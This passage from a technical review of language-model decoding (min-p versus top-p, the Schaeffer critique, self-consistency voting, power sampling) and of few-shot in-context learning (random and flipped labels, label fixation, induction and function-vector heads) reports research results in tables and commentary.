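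The pattern is less consistent in newer models. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, tested Llama 3 models on grade-school maths. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p added 2.5 points over plain sampling at 1 billion parameters and 1.7 at both 3 and 8 billion. At 70 billion it added 0.15, far less than the margin of error, but that model already scored 93% and had little room to improve. At a temperature of 1, top-p added 8.3, 8.7 and 5.2 points to the three smaller models, though all three still scored lower than with greedy search. Truncation therefore still recovered some of the accuracy lost to random sampling, even in a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters.

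On open-ended tasks, truncation made almost no difference for that 8-billion-parameter model. Kong and Lin measured how often a judge preferred its responses to a reference model's, adjusting for length. The rate was 23.4% with plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and 23.6% with top-p. Temperature mattered more. The rate was 25.7% at 0.7 and 8.6% at 1.5. The averages also don't show how many individual results changed. In simulated social situations, moving between moderate temperatures changed the outcome for 16 to 17% of the model's goals, from reached to missed or the reverse.

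Choosing the randomness well may still help at the few points where a model is unsure. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to set the temperature for each token, mainly using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On competition maths, it beat the best fixed setting by up to 10.2% for the same number of tokens. During training, they had to ignore positions where one token had more than 95% of the probability, because the choice of temperature there taught the add-on very little.

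### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p for high temperatures, which make text more varied but also make unlikely words more probable. In one of their examples, a model completes a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of light. At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, "light" drops to 34.4%, and the next candidates are "sunlight" at 8.1% and "water" at 3.4%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps all three and many worse candidates. Min-p at 0.1 sets its cut-off at 3.44% and keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

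The paper claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity in models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, especially at high temperatures, and that human readers preferred its outputs. The paper received the 18th highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, include the following, in percent correct.

| Model and method | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3 |
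|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, top-p | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, min-p | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| Mistral Large (123B), top-p | 34.4 | 29.7 | 21.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large (123B), min-p | 34.6 | 31.0 | 27.5 | 22.8 |

Min-p clearly loses less accuracy than top-p as the temperature rises. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the smaller model with min-p scores close to that at every temperature shown. With top-p its score falls far below 25%, presumably because the output no longer contains a readable answer. Mistral Large's highest score, 40.2%, came with top-p at a temperature of 0.5. The paper suggests that min-p's benefits "scale with model size", yet at a temperature of 2 its lead over top-p is 20 points on the small model and 6 on the large one.

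The maths results for Llama 3 also appear to contain an error. The 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models have identical min-p scores, to two decimal places, at temperatures of 1.5, 2 and 3. At least one set of figures is probably a copying mistake, which matters to anyone using them to study the effect of model size.

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 critique of emergent abilities, began investigating min-p after a student spent three months trying to improve on it. The student had come to think that all sampling methods were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, 2025) describes the reanalysis that followed and disputes each of the original min-p paper's main lines of evidence.

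The human ratings came from 54 people who scored stories by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for quality and diversity. Participants rated three methods, but the version the conference reviewed reported only min-p and top-p, leaving out plain sampling. Nguyen and colleagues also pooled all the ratings into a single statistical test. Half the ratings came from a "low diversity" setting with top-p at 0.1, which is nearly greedy search because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%. Top-p's poor scores in that setting pulled down its average.

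Schaeffer tested the "high diversity" setting separately, making 12 comparisons across two kinds of rating, three temperatures and two rival methods. Min-p was significantly better in two of them at the 1% level, and in none after correcting for the 12 tests. In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

The main issue with the benchmark comparisons was tuning. Someone who tries 30 settings of one method and 5 of another will tend to get a higher best score from the first, even if the methods are equally good. Schaeffer therefore ran each method with many settings on grade-school maths and compared the best scores after equal numbers of tries, from 1 to 100. On 15 of 18 models the method made little difference, and on the other three top-p was better. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same results,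 except that min-p did better on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The paper also used a language model to judge creative writing. According to Schaeffer, min-p had received much more tuning in that test, and the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). Both differences were small, and the later version of the paper reports the higher score for top-p. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which was based on a search that returned many false matches.

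Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising the paper to add the missing ratings and running a new human study. They explained that the software in their first study had applied temperature after truncation. That order removes unlikely tokens before a high temperature can raise their probability, so it masks the problem min-p was designed to solve. For the new study, they used software that applied temperature first, along with longer stories and more common top-p settings, and told participants to penalise incoherence. At a temperature of 3, one setting of min-p scored 5.8 out of 10 for quality and top-p scored 1.2.

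The order of operations cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because plain sampling has no truncation step, yet its quality score at a temperature of 2 fell from about 7.8 in the first study to between 1.0 and 1.3 in the second. The stories, instructions or other software settings must also have made a large difference.

Schaeffer argues that even the new study does not show min-p to be better. In that study, min-p wins easily at a fixed high temperature, but when the user can also choose the temperature, the best quality scores are 7.6 for min-p, 7.4 for plain sampling and 7.4 for top-p, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users pick one and keep it. That is reasonable for someone who wants very varied text, but it does not support the broader claim that min-p is the better method.

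A disputed diversity score affects whether min-p offers a better trade-off between quality and diversity. The paper reports that min-p at a temperature of 2 scored 7.8 for diversity, the highest in the new study, and 6.0 for quality. Schaeffer calculated a diversity score of 5.8 from the published data. If 5.8 is correct, min-p scored higher on both quality and diversity at a temperature of 1.

Researchers have since claimed that newer methods beat min-p. *Top-H Decoding* reports an advantage of up to 25.63% on creative writing, and Ding, Li and colleagues, in *Min-k Sampling*, criticise top-k, top-p and min-p as too sensitive to temperature. Given the min-p dispute, the first thing to check in such a claim is whether the older methods were tuned as much as the new one.

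### Makers who fix the temperature

The makers of some recent models discourage or prevent changes to these settings. Google advises developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0, because lower values can cause it to loop. This advice conflicts with the practice of lowering the temperature for tasks with one right answer. Shi and colleagues found that Llama 2 often did best on such tasks at a temperature of 0.1 or 0.2.

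One possible reason is the way developers train reasoning models. The model generates many answers, and training reinforces the correct ones. Su and colleagues point out that widely used open-source training software keeps the sampling settings fixed during this process, and that users often change them afterwards. The model then runs with settings that were not used in its training. It is uncertain whether this explains the looping in Gemini 3.

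OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Its 2025 developer guide to GPT-5 listed both settings as unsupported. Under Anthropic's 2025 documentation, users could not change temperature or top-k in Claude's extended thinking mode, and could set top-p only between 0.95 and 1. With such models, the developer decides which sampling rule is best instead of the user, and outside researchers lose a way to test that choice.

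### Voting among many answers

Random sampling has one advantage over greedy search that does not depend on the quality of a single answer, which is that it can produce several different ones. Self-consistency makes use of this. The program asks the same question many times, usually with chain-of-thought prompting, extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the answers, the result is

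the *a* for which the number of *aᵢ* equal to *a* is greatest

Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next but reinforces errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model is asked how much a price changes overall if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and it gives the correct answer, a 4% fall, in eight of 20 attempts. If the 12 wrong answers are arithmetic slips, with no more than two alike, the correct answer wins the vote even though a single attempt would usually be wrong. If all 12 are "no change", the vote returns that mistake every time the pattern repeats.

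With only two possible answers and independent attempts, the chance that the correct one wins is easy to calculate.

| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 21 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 17% |

Voting can raise or lower a model's overall accuracy if the model answers some questions like the first row and others like the second. If the model gives the same answer every time, voting uses more compute without changing the result.

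Self-consistency first helped Google's LaMDA at 68 billion parameters, but it later worked on much smaller models. Shi and colleagues tested it on grade-school maths, sampling 20 answers per question. Voting raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from 16.3% with one sampled answer to 21.9%, and that of the chat version from 25.5% to 36.9%. Both results beat every method that produced a single answer. Post-training made the choice of truncation method less important but roughly doubled the gain from voting. This may be because the chat model was right more often, so the correct answer led the vote on more questions.

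The best temperature was also higher for voting than for a single answer. The chat model's best temperature for a single answer was 0.5, but with 20 votes it scored 34.0% at 0.5 and 36.9% at 0.9. A confident model needs more randomness before its answers differ enough for voting to help. Testing voting with settings tuned for single answers would therefore underestimate it.

Voting can still improve reasoning models' accuracy on difficult questions. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its 671-billion-parameter model R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 86.7% with a vote among 64 answers. The gain is large for a model that already reasons at length, although the test has only 30 questions. Easier tests leave much less room for improvement, and voting still multiplies the computation needed for every question.

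### Sampling whole answers

Power sampling uses the probability of the whole answer to decide which answers to favour. Karan and Du proposed it for base models in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). If P(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer *x*, the method draws answers in proportion to

P(*x*)^*α*, with *α* > 1

This resembles a low temperature, but the two can favour different answers.

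Suppose that an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely answers, each with a probability of 6%. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to one answer. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, so the first appears in 69% of cases. Power sampling with *α* = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete answers. The ten answers then have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the single answer has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the second opening appears in 82% of cases. Power sampling favours openings that lead to a few likely answers over openings that lead to many unlikely ones.

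No program can list every possible answer to work out these weights, so the method approaches them by revision. It generates an answer, picks a position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there on. In the simplest version, the program accepts the new answer with probability

min(1, (P(new)/P(old))^(*α* − 1))

With *α* = 2, it always accepts an answer more probable than the current one, and half the time it accepts one that is half as probable. After many revisions, the answers occur in roughly the intended proportions. This requires the model to generate far more text than the user sees.

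Karan and Du reported that on maths, programming and science questions, power sampling brought base models close to the single-answer accuracy of versions trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes above it. The answers were also more varied than the trained models' answers. This suggests that some of what reasoning training appears to add is already present in the base model's probabilities. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how the method behaves on very large ones. The early GPT-3 user who kept only the most probable of several completions found that this worsened the largest model's poems. Highly probable poems are often clichés or famous verses, whereas a maths solution may well be correct if it is highly probable.

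Verbalized sampling is a prompting method meant to increase the variety of a post-trained model's responses. Such a model, asked for a joke five times, may tell nearly the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) traces this partly to the human ratings used in post-training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. In this method, the user or program prompts the model for several responses at once, each with a probability, and then draws one from the list. The model generates these probabilities as text, so they need not match the ones it computes.

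In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also found that more capable models gained more from it, the opposite of what happened with top-p in the Llama 2 chat models. The method requires a model to generate several distinct responses and estimate how common each one is, and a stronger model is likely to do both better. Since the method needs only a prompt, it also works on models whose makers have fixed the temperature.

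## What models learn from a few examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains some solved cases of a task, followed by a new one. In an illustration from the GPT-3 paper, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces, the prompt asks for a translation from English to French, gives three pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>" for the model to complete. When the task is to choose a label *y* for an input *x*, the program picks the label with the highest value of

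P(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *xₖ*, *yₖ*, *x*)

where *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on are the *k* examples. Without examples, it uses P(*y* | *x*).

There are two main explanations for why the examples help. In the first, task learning, the model works out from the pairs how inputs relate to outputs. In the second, task recognition, the model can already do the task, and the examples only indicate which of its abilities the user wants. GPT-3's developers called their paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* but noted that in-context learning need not mean learning a new task.

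The two explanations lead to different advice. If models learn from the pairs, the examples must be correct, and a user can teach a model an unusual rule. If models only recognise tasks, a well-worded description may replace the examples and a few wrong labels should do little harm, but examples cannot teach anything new. The balance between learning and recognition also seems to change with model size.

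### Examples as a reminder

Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach French, so a model that translates after seeing them must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in training. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, reasoned that a better prompt without examples should therefore do just as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

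| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's original | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the sentences | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the sentences | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" before the sentences | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Mention of a "masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

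On Curie, ten examples in OpenAI's format did worse than no examples in the simpler format, but this comparison changes both the format and the number of examples. Within the simpler format, ten examples made no real difference, and a single example lowered the score by 5.7 points. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the output and found that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuous text, so the example's content affected the translation that followed.

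The gain from examples again depends on the baseline. On Curie, ten examples added 9.2 points in OpenAI's format but only 0.1 in the simpler format, so most of the apparent benefit came from a poor zero-shot prompt. On Babbage, ten examples in OpenAI's format beat the simpler prompt without examples, but not the "masterful translator" prompt.

This evidence is limited because it covers only one language pair and two models. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 examples, which is higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service. They also did not know the sizes of their models. They assumed 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while later researchers have generally assumed 1.3 and 6.7 billion.

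### Random labels

If models learn from the pairing of inputs and labels, breaking the pairing should make the method fail. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets in which the model chooses from a few options, including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and common-sense questions. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the possible ones.

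Giving the examples random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on text classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

Min and colleagues report this result for 12 models, counting each of six models twice because they used it in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but GPT-3 was run on only six of the datasets because of its cost.

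Further experiments showed which parts of the examples do matter:

- **The set of labels.** Replacing the labels with random English words cost another 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but at most 2 with the channel method, in which the model does not have to produce a label.
- **The kind of text.** Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.
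- **The format.** Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

The examples therefore seem to show the model what sort of text to expect and which answers are allowed, while its training supplies the connection between them. Using more than eight examples helped little, which makes sense if a handful is enough to show the labels and format. Min and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn new tasks in the strict sense of picking up the rule that connects inputs to labels, although they do learn in the looser sense of adapting to the labels and format and becoming more accurate.

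Some results were far from the average. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by almost 14 points. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks, though it still did better than with no examples. The experiments covered only tasks where the model chooses from a set of answers, so they did not test longer outputs or examples that include reasoning steps.

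Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a rule from examples. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct, so the prompt contains no consistent rule. Even a model capable of learning one could reasonably fall back on its training. A stricter test would use examples that follow a clear rule contradicting that training.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

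Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran such a test by reversing the labels. They also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task. The table shows both changes for a prompt with two invented film reviews, and the answers a model might give for a third review, "Funny, warm and clever".

| Labels | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I will never get back" | Third review, going by the meaning of the labels | Third review, going by the examples |
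|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | bar | foo | no basis for an answer | bar |

With normal labels, a model gives the same answer whether it relies on the meaning of "positive" or on the examples, so a correct answer doesn't show which it used. If the labels are flipped, the two lead to opposite answers, so the model's answer shows which it followed. If the labels are replaced with "foo" and "bar", the model can learn what they mean only from the examples.

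The researchers tested five families of models on seven tasks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, sorting questions by type, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, or 32 for a two-label task. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 test questions per dataset. They left question sorting out of the flipped test because it has six labels.

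Researchers flipped the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true ones. A model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its normal accuracy, and one that guesses gets 50%. A model that follows the flipped labels perfectly gets 100% minus its normal accuracy.

Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped an increasing share of the labels in the prompt's examples. The smaller models' accuracy hardly fell, and it often stayed above 50% even when every label was wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with fully flipped ones, which means it followed the flipped labels in 77.5% of its answers. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

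All models did worse with meaningless labels than with normal ones, but the small models' performance dropped much more. On some tasks, only the largest models did better than guessing. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was close to guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On hate speech, it made that jump between 8 and 62 billion. On several easier tasks, including film reviews, even small models beat guessing. Larger models also gained more from additional examples.

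One test used almost no language. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a fixed formula turned those numbers into a result above a threshold. The prompt did not include the formula. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

These results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3. In the flipped-label test, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. It would be risky to use incorrect labels in examples with a model such as text-davinci-002, although the advice that labels need not be correct seemed reasonable in 2022.

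Size probably isn't the whole explanation. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed the largest GPT-3 as a "small" model because it behaved like one, so their claim that only large models follow flipped labels is partly circular. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The three PaLM models are a better comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size.

Post-training also changed how models used labels. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at using meaningless labels, especially at the smallest size, where it gained 9.6 points and almost caught up with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. But when the labels were flipped, no version of Flan-PaLM scored below random guessing. Its extra training used labels with their ordinary meanings, which probably strengthened its tendency to rely on those meanings. Not all post-training has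 this effect, because text-davinci-002, the model that followed flipped labels most clearly, was also trained to follow instructions as part of the InstructGPT series.

### Can small models follow flipped labels?

Two studies from late 2025 appear to give opposite answers on whether models can learn flipped labels from examples in the prompt. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that the models cannot learn flipped labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for every model and task.

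That figure has no bearing on the question, because the rate as calculated is always zero. Krishna Kumar describes it as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped labels, which would be a sensible measure. However, the formula counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, and these two labels always differ.

The study's accuracy figures are more useful. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the true labels for film reviews. A score below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels more often than not.

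| Model | No examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

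With eight flipped examples, the Llama base model gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for text-davinci-002. But Krishna Kumar used at most eight examples in total, while Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 for a two-label task, and Llama's accuracy was still falling quickly between four and eight examples. Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction, such as to classify the review as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped examples because it uses the labels in their normal sense. Wei and colleagues marked the text only as input and output.

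The instruction-tuned Llama resisted more than the base version, as Flan-PaLM did. Among the Gemma models, the 4-billion-parameter model resisted most, so size alone does not predict how much they resist.

The results do support the more modest claim that the relabeled examples disrupted the model's answers more than they taught it the new rule. On a news task with four topics, Krishna Kumar replaced each topic with the next one in a cycle. After eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic 43.9% of the time, the shifted one 20.8%, and neither in the remaining third or so of cases.

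Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion for even smaller models. They compared seven models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Two were state-space models, which compress earlier text into a running summary instead of referring back to each token, and two combined both designs. On 16 tasks that involve understanding a passage, all seven did better at giving flipped answers when the prompt contained flipped examples.

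Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies define success. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the test questions as well as in the prompt, and measured the improvement over a prompt with no examples. A model that normally gets 80% of two-label questions right will score 20% when the correct answers are flipped. It can improve by 30 points just by guessing at random, which raises its score to 50%. The table applies all three measures to such a model, assuming that flipped examples lower its accuracy on the true labels from 80% to 50%.

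| Study | What it measures | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Wei and colleagues | Whether accuracy against the true labels falls below 50% | 50%, so no | The model cannot override the labels' meaning |
| Wang and colleagues | Improvement in accuracy against the flipped labels | 20% → 50%, or +30 points | The model learns the flipped labels |
| Krishna Kumar | Answers that match both the true and the flipped label | 0%, as always | The model cannot override the labels' meaning |

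A positive gain in the study by Wang and colleagues therefore shows that the examples weakened the labels' usual meaning, but not that the model adopted the new one. Still, their experiments with partly random labels suggest that these models did use the pairing of inputs and labels. Accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels, contrary to the findings of Min and colleagues, and adding examples made performance worse when no more than a quarter of the labels were correct. Some of these models are much newer than GPT-J, and better training may have given them an ability that once required a larger model.

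A continuous measure gives a clearer view of the role of size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and separates two influences on the answer, the pull of the examples (*R*) and the pull of the labels' meaning (*P*). With normal labels the two add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

margin in favour of the flipped answer = *R* − *P*

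The ratio of *P* to *R* fell from 1.03 in the smallest model to 0.92, 0.88 and 0.73 in the larger ones. The margin, which is a difference in log-probability, rose from −0.03 to 0.14, 0.35 and 1.05. The flipped and true answers were almost equally probable in the smallest model, while a margin of 1.05 means that the flipped answer is nearly three times as probable as the true one.

This suggests a simple explanation for the apparent threshold. As models get larger, the influence of the examples grows steadily relative to that of the labels' usual meanings, and the most probable answer changes once the examples have more influence. A gradual change can therefore look like a sudden new ability, as it can with exact-match scores. The model size at which the answer changes will depend on the task, the number of examples, the instruction and the post-training, so there is no reason to expect a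 single size at which models begin to follow flipped labels.

### When every example has the same label

The labels in a prompt can strongly affect small models' answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models rated "dog" as more likely than "cat" in at most 12% of cases, and four of the six models in the main comparison never did. When the examples had a balanced mixture of labels, the models were right in 51 to 86% of cases.

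In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. A single correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it was the last example but had no effect when it was the first.

Liu then labelled the animals with five nonsense words in no particular order. The models gave these five words between 42% and 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. In a test with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the examples lowered its probability to between a ninth and two-thirds of what it was with balanced labels.

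This fits well with the finding by Min and colleagues that the set of labels matters more than their pairing with inputs. It also helps explain how small models can seem to resist the examples in one test and follow them in another. In a flipped-label test, both "positive" and "negative" appear in the prompt, so a model can use only those labels and still rely on their usual meaning. When only one label appears, a model that uses only the labels in the prompt has to give that one.

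Liu presents the behaviour as a failure in which copying the labels overrides the model's understanding. That is fair for a user who wanted the animals identified. However, a base model is trained to continue text, and if a nonsense word follows eight descriptions in a row, one will probably follow the ninth too. Either way, the behaviour is a problem for users, for instance when a program automatically selects the most similar past cases as examples and they all happen to have the same label.

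The effect in large models is uncertain, since the study tested only one model with 8 billion parameters and none larger. Instruction tuning did not prevent the effect when Liu used plain prompts. With the chat format from the models' post-training, the loss shrank to 18 points in a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the reverse pattern.

### Induction heads and function vectors

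Researchers have also looked for the parts of models that let them learn from examples in the prompt. Most of this work studies attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these heads, arranged in layers.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the token that followed it, "Dalloway", more probable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads might account for most in-context learning. The evidence was strong for very small models, where the researchers could remove heads and trace the computation, but mostly correlational for large models, as they acknowledged.

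*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another mechanism. Some heads produce a list of numbers that represents the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". Researchers find these heads in three steps:

1. They run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and record each head's average output.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that countries no longer match their capitals and the model does worse.
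3. They replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

The attention heads that restore the answer best are called function-vector heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs. When researchers insert it into the model's calculations, the model can often do the task even though the examples in the prompt are useless.

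Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled up to 20% of the heads at a time by replacing their outputs with an average over all tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In the smallest model, disabling either kind reduced accuracy about equally. In larger models, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size.

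Heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function-vector heads, and vice versa, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling the heads that ranked at the top for the other mechanism. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

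Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they studied small models and did not separate the overlapping heads. The main reason, though, was that they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads affect that measure in all but the smallest models. But researchers had used the term "in-context learning" both for this improvement in prediction and for doing a task from ten examples, which are different abilities.

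The two mechanisms may be stages of the same development. In saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more effective function-vector heads.

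A function vector seems to call up a task that the model already knows, which would make it evidence for task recognition. But most of the research has used tasks of that kind, such as naming capitals or translating single words. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors mattered much less on tasks that require understanding a passage, including the sentiment and hate speech tasks on which most label-flipping studies rely. In one 1.5-billion-parameter transformer, inserting function vectors worsened performance on those tasks. The growing importance of function-vector heads in larger models therefore does not explain why larger models follow flipped labels.

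Liu shows that the examples can suppress an answer the model has already computed. In a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters, decoding the middle layers gave the right animal almost every time, even when every example was labeled "cat". The last few layers then replaced it with "cat". In a Pythia model of the same size, Liu replaced the attention outputs of three layers on the all-"cat" prompt with those from a prompt with balanced labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as with the balanced prompt.

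### Are larger models easier to mislead?

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that a small model uses only the most important features of its input, while a large model uses many more. The extra features help if the task depends on them. Otherwise they add noise, and bad examples mislead a large model more easily.

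Their first setting replaces language with a simple numerical task. Each input is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The model is a single attention layer without the usual non-linear steps, and its size is *r*, the number of independent features it can use (technically, the rank of a matrix). Shi and colleagues proved that the best model of size *r* uses the *r* features that vary most in the training data and ignores the rest. If the model trained on long prompts, its expected squared error is approximately

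*U* + [(*r* + 1)*S* + *rU* + *rσ*²] / *M*

Here *M* is the number of examples in the prompt and *σ*² is the amount of random noise in their labels. *S* is the part of the task that depends on features the model uses, and *U* is the part that depends on features it ignores. A larger *r* reduces *U* but increases the term in brackets.

If a task depends equally on the four most important of eight features, and *S* and *U* add up to 1, the formula gives these errors.

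| Model size | 16 examples, no label noise | 16 examples, *σ*² = 1 | 160 examples, *σ*² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| *r* = 4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| *r* = 8 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The smallest model misses half of the task, and more examples do not help it much. The largest model uses four unnecessary features. With 16 examples, label noise increases error by 0.13 in the smallest model, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.50 in the largest.

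In the second setting, the label depends on whether two hidden features agree, which a weighted sum cannot express. The model has two layers, and its size is the number of attention heads. The best small model contains a subset of the heads in the best large one. If only two of eight features matter, the small model needs four heads and the large one has eight. Both pick up the useful signal, but the average squared noise is half as large in the small model.

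The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The models train on prompts made of examples instead of ordinary text, and the analysis concerns the best possible model of each size, which real training may not produce. Rank and the number of heads are only rough stand-ins for the size of a language model. Large models are most clearly at a disadvantage when the small model already covers all the features the task needs. On a harder task, the extra features may help more than the added noise hurts.

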